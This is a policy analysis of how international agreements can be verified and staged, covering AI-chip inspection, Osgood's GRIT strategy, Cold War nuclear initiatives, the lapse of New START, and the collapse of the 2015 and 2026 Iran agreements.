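Governments have so far agreed to very little about AI that an inspector could check. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), so there is no stage that anyone could certify as complete. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by mostly American, British and Chinese researchers, examines how to turn such goals into concrete claims that each country could check.

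Most proposals start with the chips, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised ones in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to check that a country is using its declared chips as it says and within the rules. Inspectors also have to check that it has no undeclared chips, or undeclared uses of declared ones.

Inspectors could count declared chips in data centres and install cameras as soon as governments let them in, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as deployable today, though inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Governments could also interview staff and reward whistleblowers without new technology, but how well this works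 depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

It is much harder to establish what the chips are computing without exposing a company's or a state's secrets. Engineers could build checks into the chips, or attach devices that monitor their network traffic or power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of development. Some simpler tools are closer to being ready. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to locate a chip by timing its replies to trusted servers. The method is new, but it does not require a visit.

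Large hidden data centres are easier to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. One image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a supermarket or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if its owner actively hides it.

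A ban on AI research would be harder still to verify. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable, although many ideas also need larger, more visible tests to show whether they work at scale. He lists 28 ways to check compliance, including search warrants, sting operations and AI systems that screen a company's code. An AI inspector could protect trade secrets by reporting only violations, but it would have to be hard to trick.

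Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent layers of checks. If each layer had the error rates of the middling inspector, all six would miss about one breach in a million. But at least one layer would raise a false alarm in 26% of compliant stages, and over ten such stages a false alarm would be almost certain. The parties therefore need responses short of ending the deal. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then investigating the suspicious site more closely, then using more intrusive methods. In an extreme case, the inspectors could demand that some chips be switched off while they investigate.

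### Passing the wrong test

A milestone inspection checks whether B carried out the terms. It does not check whether A should have accepted them, so even a perfect inspector would not have helped community A once its delegate had settled for 30 units.

Baker and colleagues separate these questions for AI agreements. Even if inspectors proved that a country had trained its AI model with less computing power than the agreed limit, someone would still have to work out whether the limit prevents the harm it was meant to prevent.

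The same delegates negotiate the milestones and the other terms of the deal. If B can manipulate A's delegate into accepting 30 units, it may also talk the delegate into a milestone that B will pass whatever it does. For example, the agreement might let inspectors visit only the sites that B declares, or it might ban data centres above 10 megawatts when B can do the same work by linking a hundred smaller ones. The inspectors would then send A's principal one clean report after another, and each would make the principal less likely to reread the terms.

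## What did graduated reciprocal concessions achieve in arms control?

Tranches and inspections require an agreement, and rivals who distrust each other may never reach one. In 1962, Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, a plan for two such rivals to start disarming without waiting for a treaty. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

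Osgood got the idea from the arms race. In a talk at Harvard, reported by the student newspaper in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he argued that the great powers had become used to answering each other's every move. If a new missile on one side reliably led to a new missile on the other, then withdrawing a missile might lead the other side to withdraw one too.

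### Osgood's rules

The side that goes first publicly announces each step before taking it, explains that the step is part of a deliberate policy to reduce tension, and invites the other side to reciprocate in some form. The invitation should not be a specific demand, because a tense rival would probably think it asked too much (Bunn, 2023, *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*).

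The first steps should be large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger the side taking them. That side keeps its ability to retaliate throughout. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon, quotes further rules from Osgood's book. The steps should vary, and some should concern trade, science or law rather than weapons. The rival should not be able to predict where or when the next one will come. The steps also have to be sincere, because Osgood thought allies and enemies would soon see through a pretence.

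If the rival reciprocates, the first side takes a somewhat larger step. If the rival does something hostile, the first side responds firmly enough to show that it has not become weak, but not so harshly that it rules out further progress. If the rival does nothing, the first side keeps taking small steps.

This last rule is the biggest departure from the swap between A and B, in which A stops as soon as B fails to deliver. Osgood included it because a suspicious rival may take the first concession for a trick. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is sincere. A sincere A would take every step, while an insincere A would take each one half the time. B should then raise its estimate to 18% after one step, 47% after three and 78% after five.

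But these figures hold only if an insincere A would often avoid the steps. If the steps require so little sacrifice that an insincere A would take each one nine times out of ten, five steps raise B's estimate only from 10% to 16%. Osgood therefore needed steps that were safe for the giver but still hard to dismiss, and two hostile states may not always have any.

### GRIT in the laboratory

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested the strategy with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 30 rounds, a player chose whether to cooperate with an opponent or exploit it. There were 32 individual players and 32 groups that played as a team. They were told, in effect, that they faced a person, but the opponent's moves followed one of four programmes:

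| Programme | How the opponent behaved |
|---|---|
| GRIT | Stated its general intention, announced its specific choices and retaliated to some extent when exploited |
| Competitive | Announced its choices in order to deceive |
| Tit-for-tat | Copied the player's last move and said nothing |
| Control | Cooperated half the time |

GRIT produced more cooperation than any of the other three, and it worked as well on groups as on individuals. The second finding matters for arms control because groups had tended to be less conciliatory than individuals in earlier research.

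The advantage did not last, though. In the final ten rounds, all four programmes cooperated every time without announcing anything, and towards the end players cooperated about as much whichever programme they had faced, even if it had lied to them earlier. Steady good behaviour seems to have made up for a bad record within about ten rounds. That is encouraging for a state that wants to repair its reputation, but it could also help one that only wants to look trustworthy just before a large transfer.

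The GRIT programme combined promises, announcements and retaliation, so the experiment could not show which of them mattered. There are also good reasons to doubt that its result holds for states. Players could see exactly what their opponent had done in the last round, whereas a government may never learn whether its rival destroyed a warhead or moved it elsewhere. Players also had no allies to reassure or elections to win. And a player who was exploited in one round had the same choices in the next, while a state that gives up too much may be weaker from then on. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a strategy like GRIT can get people to cooperate more, but poor evidence about how large a concession a state can safely make.

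### The thaw of 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington that closely resembled Osgood's opening move. He called on both sides to change their approach to the Cold War and announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere while the powers negotiated a test ban.

The Soviet Union stopped jamming Western radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in its two main newspapers. Five days after the speech, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days and completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in about a month and a half. Over the following months, in what Khrushchev called "a policy of reciprocal example", both sides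 announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and each pulled some troops back from the front line in Central Europe. Bunn notes that the two sides discussed these later steps informally beforehand but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni named this episode the Kennedy experiment. By his account, Moscow had not cheated, but the experiment began to stall that autumn because West Germany and other allies objected, an election year was approaching, and the administration worried that public hopes were too high. The Soviets had also started to propose their own steps, so Washington had to match them or spoil the mood, and it risked losing control of the process. Osgood's method lets either side choose the next subject, so a government that starts the exchange may soon face requests it never planned to grant.

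In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Bunn points out that reciprocal steps continued under President Johnson, so he thinks Etzioni's account ends too early.

It is also uncertain whether anyone was deliberately following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later, and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech. If Bundy was right, the events of 1963 show that a strategy like Osgood's can work, but they didn't test what happens when a government deliberately carries out his plan.

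The missile crisis is an obvious rival explanation, because both governments had just come close to nuclear war and had strong reasons to want a hotline and a calmer relationship regardless of Kennedy's June speech. The speed of the Soviet response suggests that the speech affected the timing, but we can't tell from a single case how much would have happened without it.

The concessions were also modest. The test ban left both countries free to test underground, and they did. Clinton St. Quarterly observes that neither side gave up anything that would "foreclose future options". If relations worsened again, either government could resume atmospheric tests, restart a production line or send troops back to the front.

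### Eight days in 1991

The second major case involved much larger cuts. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. Mikhail Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar cuts. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, added more in January 1992. These pledges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

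*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) describes what each side gave up. The United States removed about 1,000 nuclear artillery shells and 700 short-range missile warheads from Europe and destroyed them, along with another 400 held at home. It took all nuclear weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, then destroyed about half of its naval tactical weapons and stored the rest. Gorbachev promised to destroy all Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to take tactical weapons off ships and submarines. Yeltsin later said Russia would destroy half of its air-defence warheads, half of its air-launched tactical weapons and a third of its naval ones.

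Between December 1990 and December 1994, the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979, the country's largest cut in so short a time. But several of the pledges required little sacrifice, because the side making them had already lost the weapons or no longer wanted them.

| Pledge in autumn 1991 | Why it was cheap |
|---|---|
| The US destroys its ground-launched tactical warheads | Allies increasingly opposed modernising them, and some US commanders thought conventional weapons could do much of their work |
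| The US cancels two mobile long-range missiles and a new short-range missile for aircraft | The Senate had voted against funding them earlier that month |
| The Soviet Union takes its strategic bombers off alert | They were not routinely on alert |
| The Soviet Union retires three more missile submarines | It already planned to eliminate them to meet the limits in START, a treaty on long-range weapons signed that July |
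| The Soviet Union goes 1,000 strategic warheads below the START limit of 6,000 | It probably could not have sustained 6,000 |

The initiatives were reciprocal but hardly graduated. Bush committed to most of his cuts whether or not the Soviets reciprocated, rather than starting with a small test of their intentions. A hardline coup against Gorbachev had failed in August, and American officials feared that the Soviet government would lose control of its warheads as the country broke up. They wanted Moscow to gather and destroy the small, portable ones quickly, without years of negotiation.

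Moscow had its own reasons to agree. It was short of money and wanted to bring its tactical weapons back from the other Soviet republics. Koch suggests those republics would be more willing to hand them over if Moscow was going to destroy them as part of an exchange with the United States. Bush's announcement therefore probably made it easier for Gorbachev to bring the weapons back, which he already wanted to do.

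The conditional offers did much worse. Gorbachev proposed two further cuts in tactical weapons that he would make only if the United States did the same, and Yeltsin proposed five reciprocal steps, one of which repeated an offer of Gorbachev's. The United States accepted none of them. Bush's most important conditional offer, to give up land-based missiles with multiple warheads if Russia did too, led to the START II treaty, which never came into force. If reciprocity had been the main reason for the cuts, the conditional offers should have been more successful. The record fits better with two governments that each wanted to get rid of many weapons and found it easier to do so together.

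Nobody verified the cuts. The two governments exchanged progress reports at first, but Russia's became less and less informative until the exchange stopped. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia's foreign ministry later said it had carried out its reductions "practically" in full. Washington disputes this, according to the Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, though Moscow seems to have brought all Soviet nuclear weapons back to Russian territory.

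Even an honest report might have misled the Americans. Gorbachev had promised to put some warheads in "central storage", which many in the United States took to mean storage far from the bases that would use them. Koch concludes that the term seems to have meant only that a different branch of the defence ministry would control the warheads. Inspectors could not have settled the dispute without an agreed definition of the term.

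Still, the American officials Koch interviewed considered the initiatives a success. They had wanted to make the cuts anyway, so partial Russian compliance was better than none. This is the safest kind of first step, because the giver benefits even if the other side does not reciprocate. In the swap between A and B, by contrast, A loses 1 for each unit it hands over without a return.

The lack of a treaty also had a political advantage. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) classifies the initiatives as measures a president can take without legislative approval. But a later president can drop such a measure just as easily. Several Russian officials have since denied that the pledges still bind their country. In 2010, the US Senate insisted that the government seek verifiable cuts in tactical weapons, which Koch reads as opposition to another round of unilateral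 steps.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. The two countries stopped inspecting each other's bases during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026). By the end, each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence to judge whether the other was within the limits.

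About four months before the treaty expired, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did too. Donald Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but he apparently had not answered the offer by the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day the treaty ended, he called for a new and better one. His officials wanted it to include China, which has refused three-way talks, arguing that the two larger arsenals should shrink first.

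The Russian offer was much more cautious than anything in 1963 or 1991. Both sides would have refrained from adding weapons without having to remove any, and either could have backed out within the year. Osgood might have objected that Russia made a specific request and waited for the answer. A few days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, came closer to Osgood's method by declaring that his country would hold its forces steady for as long as the United States did. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) also covers a media report that negotiators had discussed an informal understanding, but a senior State Department official said he knew of no such agreement.

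Little has come of this since. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian daily Kommersant, cited a source who said there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman called arms talks long overdue, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026).

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that there were still no negotiations by December.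 It suggests that all three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their forces to make talks easier.

The three presidents made a general statement of their intentions, as the GRIT programme did in the laboratory. But the programme also announced specific choices and made a move in every round that the other side could see. The presidents committed to no visible next step, so none of them has anything to reciprocate yet.

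The expiry also shows how much of the earlier disarmament a government could undo. The United States kept many of the warheads it took off its missiles. CFR cites some estimates that it could deploy another 1,900 within a decade, and Russia has even more in reserve. Congress has provided $62 million to reopen missile tubes that the Navy had closed on its submarines. Reloading takes time and money, but neither country needs the other to return anything.

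### When the concession cannot be taken back

Osgood wanted the first steps to be reversible so that a state could withdraw them, losing little, if its rival did not respond. A state can therefore reasonably continue for a while without a reply. If A makes five unanswered gestures and then reverses them, it has lost some time and perhaps some pride. A would lose far more by transferring five star systems that B then sends beyond recall.

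Nuclear powers also had an unusual safety margin. Once a country has enough warheads to destroy its rival even after suffering any attack, a thousand more may add little to its security, so it can give up its least useful weapons first and remain almost as safe. Space resources may have no such surplus, because a group that wants as much wellbeing as the universe can hold may value the hundredth galaxy as much as the first. And if B can use what it receives to build up its power, each concession reduces A's ability to retaliate, which Osgood wanted the giver to keep.

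A could still begin with reversible steps, such as sharing information, delaying a launch or letting B use a site under a short lease. These might show whether B is willing to cooperate at all, but they are weaker evidence of how B will behave once A offers something B can keep. In the Vienna and Konstanz experiments, many receivers returned trust at low stakes because they hoped to get more later.

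Making each step larger than the last adds to the problem. Suppose A wants to transfer 100 units and doubles its step each time B reciprocates, sending 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, then the remaining 37. After five successful exchanges, A has handed over only 31 units, with the other 69 left for the last two steps. B has so far reciprocated steps of at most 16 units, half the size of the next one. If B keeps the sixth instalment and sends nothing back, A permanently loses 32 units.

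A also risks giving up too much if its delegate misjudges what B is offering. A signed swap specifies what each side owes, but under GRIT the delegate has to decide whether B's reply is a fair match. The Soviet offer to take bombers off an alert they were not on shows how little a generous-sounding reply can contain. Suppose each of B's concessions is worth a tenth of A's, but A's delegate accepts it as equal and keeps doubling. After six steps, A has given up 63 units and received the equivalent of about 6, even though both delegates can truthfully report that the other side has responded every time.

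Yet an informal exchange has one advantage over a signed schedule, because either side can stop without committing a breach. If A's principal checks the delegate's valuations after the third step, it will find that it has given 7 units for less than 1, and it can stop there because it never promised a fourth step.

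## What happened to the stages, held-back money and expiry dates in the Iran agreements?

Iran has made two agreements that combined stages, inspections, held-back money and time limits, and both have collapsed. The first was the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or Iran nuclear deal, signed in July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Germany. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others lifted sanctions. The deal was meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce a nuclear bomb from two or three months to a year, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026). Iran says it has never had a weapons programme. The second agreement, a memorandum with the United States in June 2026, was supposed to end a war but began to break down within two weeks.

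### From Adoption Day to Termination Day

The 2015 deal tied its steps to five named days.

| Day | Date | What happened or was due |
|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | 14 July 2015 | The negotiators concluded the deal |
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | The deal took effect, and Iran began to dismantle equipment |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | Inspectors confirmed Iran's first steps, and the main nuclear sanctions ended |
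| Transition Day | 18 October 2023, or sooner if inspectors concluded that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use | The US and the EU were to end further sanctions, and Iran was to seek ratification of a stricter inspection agreement |
| Termination Day | 18 October 2025 | The UN Security Council was to stop dealing with Iran's nuclear programme |

Implementation Day was the main milestone. Before it, Iran had to remove about two-thirds of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and put them in storage monitored by the IAEA. It had to reduce its enriched uranium to 300 kg, and it shipped most of the excess to Russia. It also had to remove the core of its Arak reactor and fill the core with concrete, so that the reactor could not produce plutonium for a bomb.

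The American and European governments issued their orders lifting sanctions on Adoption Day, but the orders took effect only when the IAEA reported that Iran had finished the required nuclear steps. This worked much like escrow, except that each government held its own order rather than giving it to a third party. Iran spent three months dismantling equipment before it received the main sanctions relief, which came within hours of the report.

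From then on, the two sides mostly had to refrain from doing things. Iran had to stay within its limits, and the other parties could not reimpose the sanctions. These duties ended at different times.

| Term | Length | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UN limits on arms sales | 5 years | October 2020 |
| UN limits on missiles | 8 years | October 2023 |
| Snapback of UN sanctions | 10 years | October 2025 |
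| Cap of 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67%, and a stock of at most 300 kg | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons | No limit | None |

The JCPOA barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67%, a level that can fuel a power station, while a bomb normally needs about 90%. The Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025) gives ten years for this limit, but the deal's text sets it at 15. Snapback, the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions, would have expired more than five years before the limit it was most needed to enforce.

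### How one country could bring the sanctions back

Snapback is the automatic return of earlier penalties after a complaint of breach. To impose sanctions, the Security Council normally has to pass a new resolution, which requires nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have blocked one.

Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council endorsed the deal, prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. Any participant could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to perform. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or the old sanctions would return. The United States, Britain and France could each restore the sanctions alone by vetoing that resolution. A veto preserves the outcome that follows when the Council does nothing, and Resolution 2231 changed that outcome from continued relief to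 renewed sanctions.

Snapback was fast enough for the danger it was meant to address. It took a little over two months, including the dispute procedure that was supposed to come first, and the warning time was about a year. But the accuser could use it without an inspector or a court confirming the breach. Iran also stated in the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments. This made snapback a poor answer to a small breach, because using it would probably end the whole deal.

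### What each side could take back

Some concessions were much easier than others for the side making them to undo. The table lists each side's concessions from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Concession | What it took to undo |
|---|---|
| **Iran** | |
| Giving inspectors extra access | A government order, although inspectors kept what they had learned |
| Storing centrifuges | Reinstalling them |
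| Sending enriched uranium abroad | Enriching more, since Iran could not demand the old stock back |
| Filling the Arak core with concrete | Building a new core |
| **The other parties** | |
| Waiving US sanctions | A decision by the president |
| Lifting UN sanctions | A complaint by one participant, then 30 days |
| Letting Iran sell oil and use its frozen money | Impossible for money Iran had already spent |

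American critics focused on the last row, because no later president could recover the money. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, worried about the waivers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he feared that Washington would lock Iran into the deal without meaningfully lifting sanctions. Iran had to do physical work before it received much in return, while the United States could cancel its most valuable continuing concession with a signature.

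### Withdrawal and snapback

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year while European governments tried, with little success, to protect its trade from the sanctions.

From 2019, Iran exceeded the limits one at a time. It announced its steps in advance and said it would reverse them if it got the promised relief. This was close to Osgood's method in reverse, with each side adding pressure in the hope that the other would make a concession. This approach didn't work either. Iran was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021, and by October 2025 it reportedly held about 400 kg at that level. That would be enough for nine bombs if Iran enriched it further, by the IAEA's yardstick of roughly 42 kg per bomb.

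In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but most of the Security Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany still had the right until Termination Day, but because the procedure took 30 days, they had to start it by 18 September 2025. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran restored inspections and returned to talks. When that failed, they filed their complaint on 28 August, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The old UN sanctions returned on 28 September.

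Termination Day came three weeks after the snapback. Iran, Russia and China reject the snapback as illegitimate, so the parties disagree about whether the Security Council's restrictions returned or expired on schedule.

Snapback worked mechanically, in that the sanctions returned over the objections of two permanent members. But it did not restore a limit on Iran's uranium, and it had little deterrent value left because the American sanctions that did most of the damage had already been back in force for seven years. The Carnegie Endowment writes that Tehran expected the UN sanctions to have mostly a "psychological" effect. Snapback had also become too slow. In 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said Iran was probably one or two weeks away from being able to produce enough material for a bomb.

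### Did the expiry dates or the withdrawal end the 2015 deal?

The deal's American critics argued that Iran could obey every rule, wait for the limits to end and then build a much larger enrichment programme legally, with an economy that had recovered from sanctions. Trump cited the expiry dates as one reason for leaving. On this view, the dates doomed the deal by making it unacceptable to a large part of Washington from the start. Khamenei later said that he too had opposed the ten-year timeline, but because he wanted a shorter one.

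Defenders of the deal blame the US withdrawal. At that point, the cap on centrifuges had more than seven years to run and the limit on enrichment had almost 13. Iran began breaching the deal only after it had lost most of the economic benefit. Permanent limits might also have been impossible to get, since Khamenei opposed even ten-year limits. The arms control scholar Steven Miller, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, said no other state had ever willingly accepted as many constraints as Iran did.

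The record supports the second view of how the deal ended. No limit on enrichment expired while the United States was a member, so nobody found out whether Iran would have waited for the limits to expire and then expanded. But the critics may have been right that the terms were bad. Their complaint would have applied even if Iran had kept every promise, so inspections and snapback could not address it. No review under the deal could change the expiry dates without Iran's consent, so a president who disliked them had to persuade Iran to change them, accept them or leave the deal.

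### Fourteen points

On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. After a ceasefire on 8 April, the United States blockaded Iranian ports. In June, the United States and Iran agreed on a 14-point memorandum. Axios' *READ* published the text as an American official read it to reporters, so the exact wording may differ slightly.

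The published text carries no date, but the best supported signing date is 17 June. Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that Trump signed in Versailles and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed in Tehran that day. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) gives the same date for Trump's signature. Some accounts say 18 June, and Raufoglu's *US Officials Disclose Details Of Framework Deal With Iran* described plans for a ceremony in Switzerland on the 19th.

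The memorandum declared the war over and gave the governments up to 60 days to reach a final deal, which they could extend by mutual consent. Some duties began at once:

- Iran would use its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage through the strait, without charge for 60 days, and would leave its nuclear programme as it was.
- The United States would begin to lift its blockade and finish within 30 days. Meanwhile, it would apparently let ships through in proportion to the traffic Iran restored in the strait.
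- The United States would also waive its sanctions on Iranian oil and make Iran's frozen funds available.

The final deal would settle how far Iran could enrich uranium, when the remaining sanctions would end, and how to carry out a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium at home under IAEA supervision. Dilution would be easier to reverse than sending the uranium abroad, because Iran could enrich it again. According to Arms Control Today's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* (2026), the new Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, reportedly feared that giving up the material would leave Iran more vulnerable to attack.

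Five days before the signing, an American official said that Iran would get economic rewards if it met its obligations, as ABC News' *What the US says is in the potential Iran war agreement* (2026) reported. The signed text was more generous, because it let Iran sell oil immediately, before it had diluted any uranium. Members of both American parties criticised this as a win for Iran. The memorandum promised waivers until sanctions ended, without setting a date, but the Treasury limited the concession by issuing a licence that ran only to 21 August.

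On 29 June, an American official said that Qatar planned to release $6 billion of the frozen money for Iran to spend on American food, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Iran pause strikes but disagree over next steps on talks*. But the eleventh point of the memorandum let Iran's central bank choose who received the money. It also left the procedure for releasing the funds to the coming negotiations. The thirteenth point said those negotiations would start only after the release had begun, so, read literally, each step had to wait for the other.

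### Sixty days from when?

The first breakdown was over the strait. Iran thought the memorandum gave it authority over shipping there, and it attacked vessels that used channels outside its waters. The United States responded with air strikes before the end of June. Trump called the agreement "over" on 7 July, and by mid-August the United States had restored its blockade and its oil sanctions, before the Treasury's licence was due to expire.

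Washington insisted that the strait be open before it did anything more, while Tehran insisted that the United States first honour its June commitments, including the release of the frozen money. In Stephen (2026), *Trump's 60-day Iran deadline expires. The war goes on*, Nate Swanson of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls the memorandum a flawed document that was "hurried out when it wasn't ready for prime time" and failed to settle the most urgent issue, the strait.

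They also disagreed about when the 60 days began. Counting from 17 June, the period ended on 16 August, though many reports gave the 17th. But a senior Iranian source told Reuters that Iran did not think the period had begun, according to The National. The text gives this argument some support, because the third point sets a maximum of 60 days without saying when they start, and the thirteenth makes the talks depend on both sides first beginning to carry out their immediate duties. If the United States had not done so, Iran could argue that the talks, and so their deadline, had never started.

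When the period lapsed, the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that the two governments had agreed to extend it. Turkey's Anadolu news agency reported the same, citing Pakistani government sources. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that a senior Iranian official denied any talks about an extension. Neither government appears to have confirmed one.

The confusion mattered little in practice, because the memorandum attached few consequences to the deadline. The oil waivers were to last until the sanctions ended, and the nuclear freeze until a final deal, so both could have continued indefinitely if no deal was reached. Whatever happened in the talks, the United States had to end its blockade within 30 days, and both sides had to stop fighting permanently.

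### The position in December 2026

On 26 September, Trump said he had rejected an Iranian proposal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and end the fighting within seven days (Hunnicutt, Hafezi and AlaaElDin, 2026, *Trump rejects Iranian proposal to open Hormuz and end fighting*). By early November, a new preliminary deal seemed close. Sources near the Qatari and Pakistani mediators told the London newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed that Iran had made concessions on its nuclear programme and the United States on frozen funds, The Moscow Times reported. Citing the same newspaper, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported that Washington had approved a draft, which the two sides would carry out in stages before resuming talks.

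Kommersant's *Al Arabiya* (2026) relayed claims from Al Arabiya's sources that the United States would accept enrichment to 3.67%, the same limit as in 2015, and that Iran had agreed. According to these sources, the two sides were ready to discuss the return of IAEA inspectors, and Washington would unfreeze between $6 billion and $9 billion under a larger deal to follow. But in *US and Iran near possible nuclear breakthrough as American military buildup continues* (Ben Kimon and Ben Ari, 2026), an Iranian official said Tehran was still waiting for "practical steps" from Washington to build trust. Washington, meanwhile, was preparing to send another aircraft carrier.

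No deal had followed by early December. In late November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was promoting a plan to reopen the strait in two days, but the two governments had not reached the point of carrying it out, according to Press TV's *Iran, US yet to reach point of implementing two-day plan* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported that on 5 December he called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations. The same day, an Iranian naval commander said the strait remained closed and that traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month before the war to five or six a day, about 5% of the earlier rate.

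### Which devices limited the losses?

The inspections before Implementation Day protected the powers that lifted the sanctions, because those powers withheld most of the relief until the IAEA had confirmed Iran's physical steps. Those steps kept some of their value after the deal failed, because Iran had to rebuild its uranium stock from a small base when it began to exceed the limits in 2019. The 2026 memorandum had no comparable milestone. The two governments planned working groups on monitoring and disputes, but the fighting resumed within days of the plan's announcement, and each government judged for itself whether the strait was open.

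Iran had much less protection in 2015. It could respond to the American withdrawal by expanding its programme, but that did not restore the trade it had lost. A bond that the United States would forfeit if it reimposed sanctions while Iran was complying might have helped, but it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to one.

Temporary oil waivers limited what the United States gave away in 2026. It could stop new sales within weeks, though Iran kept whatever it had earned. Holding back the frozen money also protected Washington, since by August Iran was still demanding its release. But withholding the money gave Iran a reason to keep the strait closed, and the closure gave Washington a reason to keep withholding it. Schelling's Red Cross donors had the same problem, and small matched payments could have reduced it. The memorandum came close to this by tying the blockade to traffic in the strait,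 but it did not tie the money to traffic. It could, for example, have released $100 million for every 2% of normal traffic that an agreed observer counted over a week.

The expiry dates set deadlines more than they limited losses. Those in the 2015 agreement gave Iran an eventual way out of the limits, but also forced the Europeans to use snapback in 2025 or lose it. The 60-day window in 2026 was supposed to hurry the negotiators. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, thought each side instead expected that waiting would make the other more desperate.

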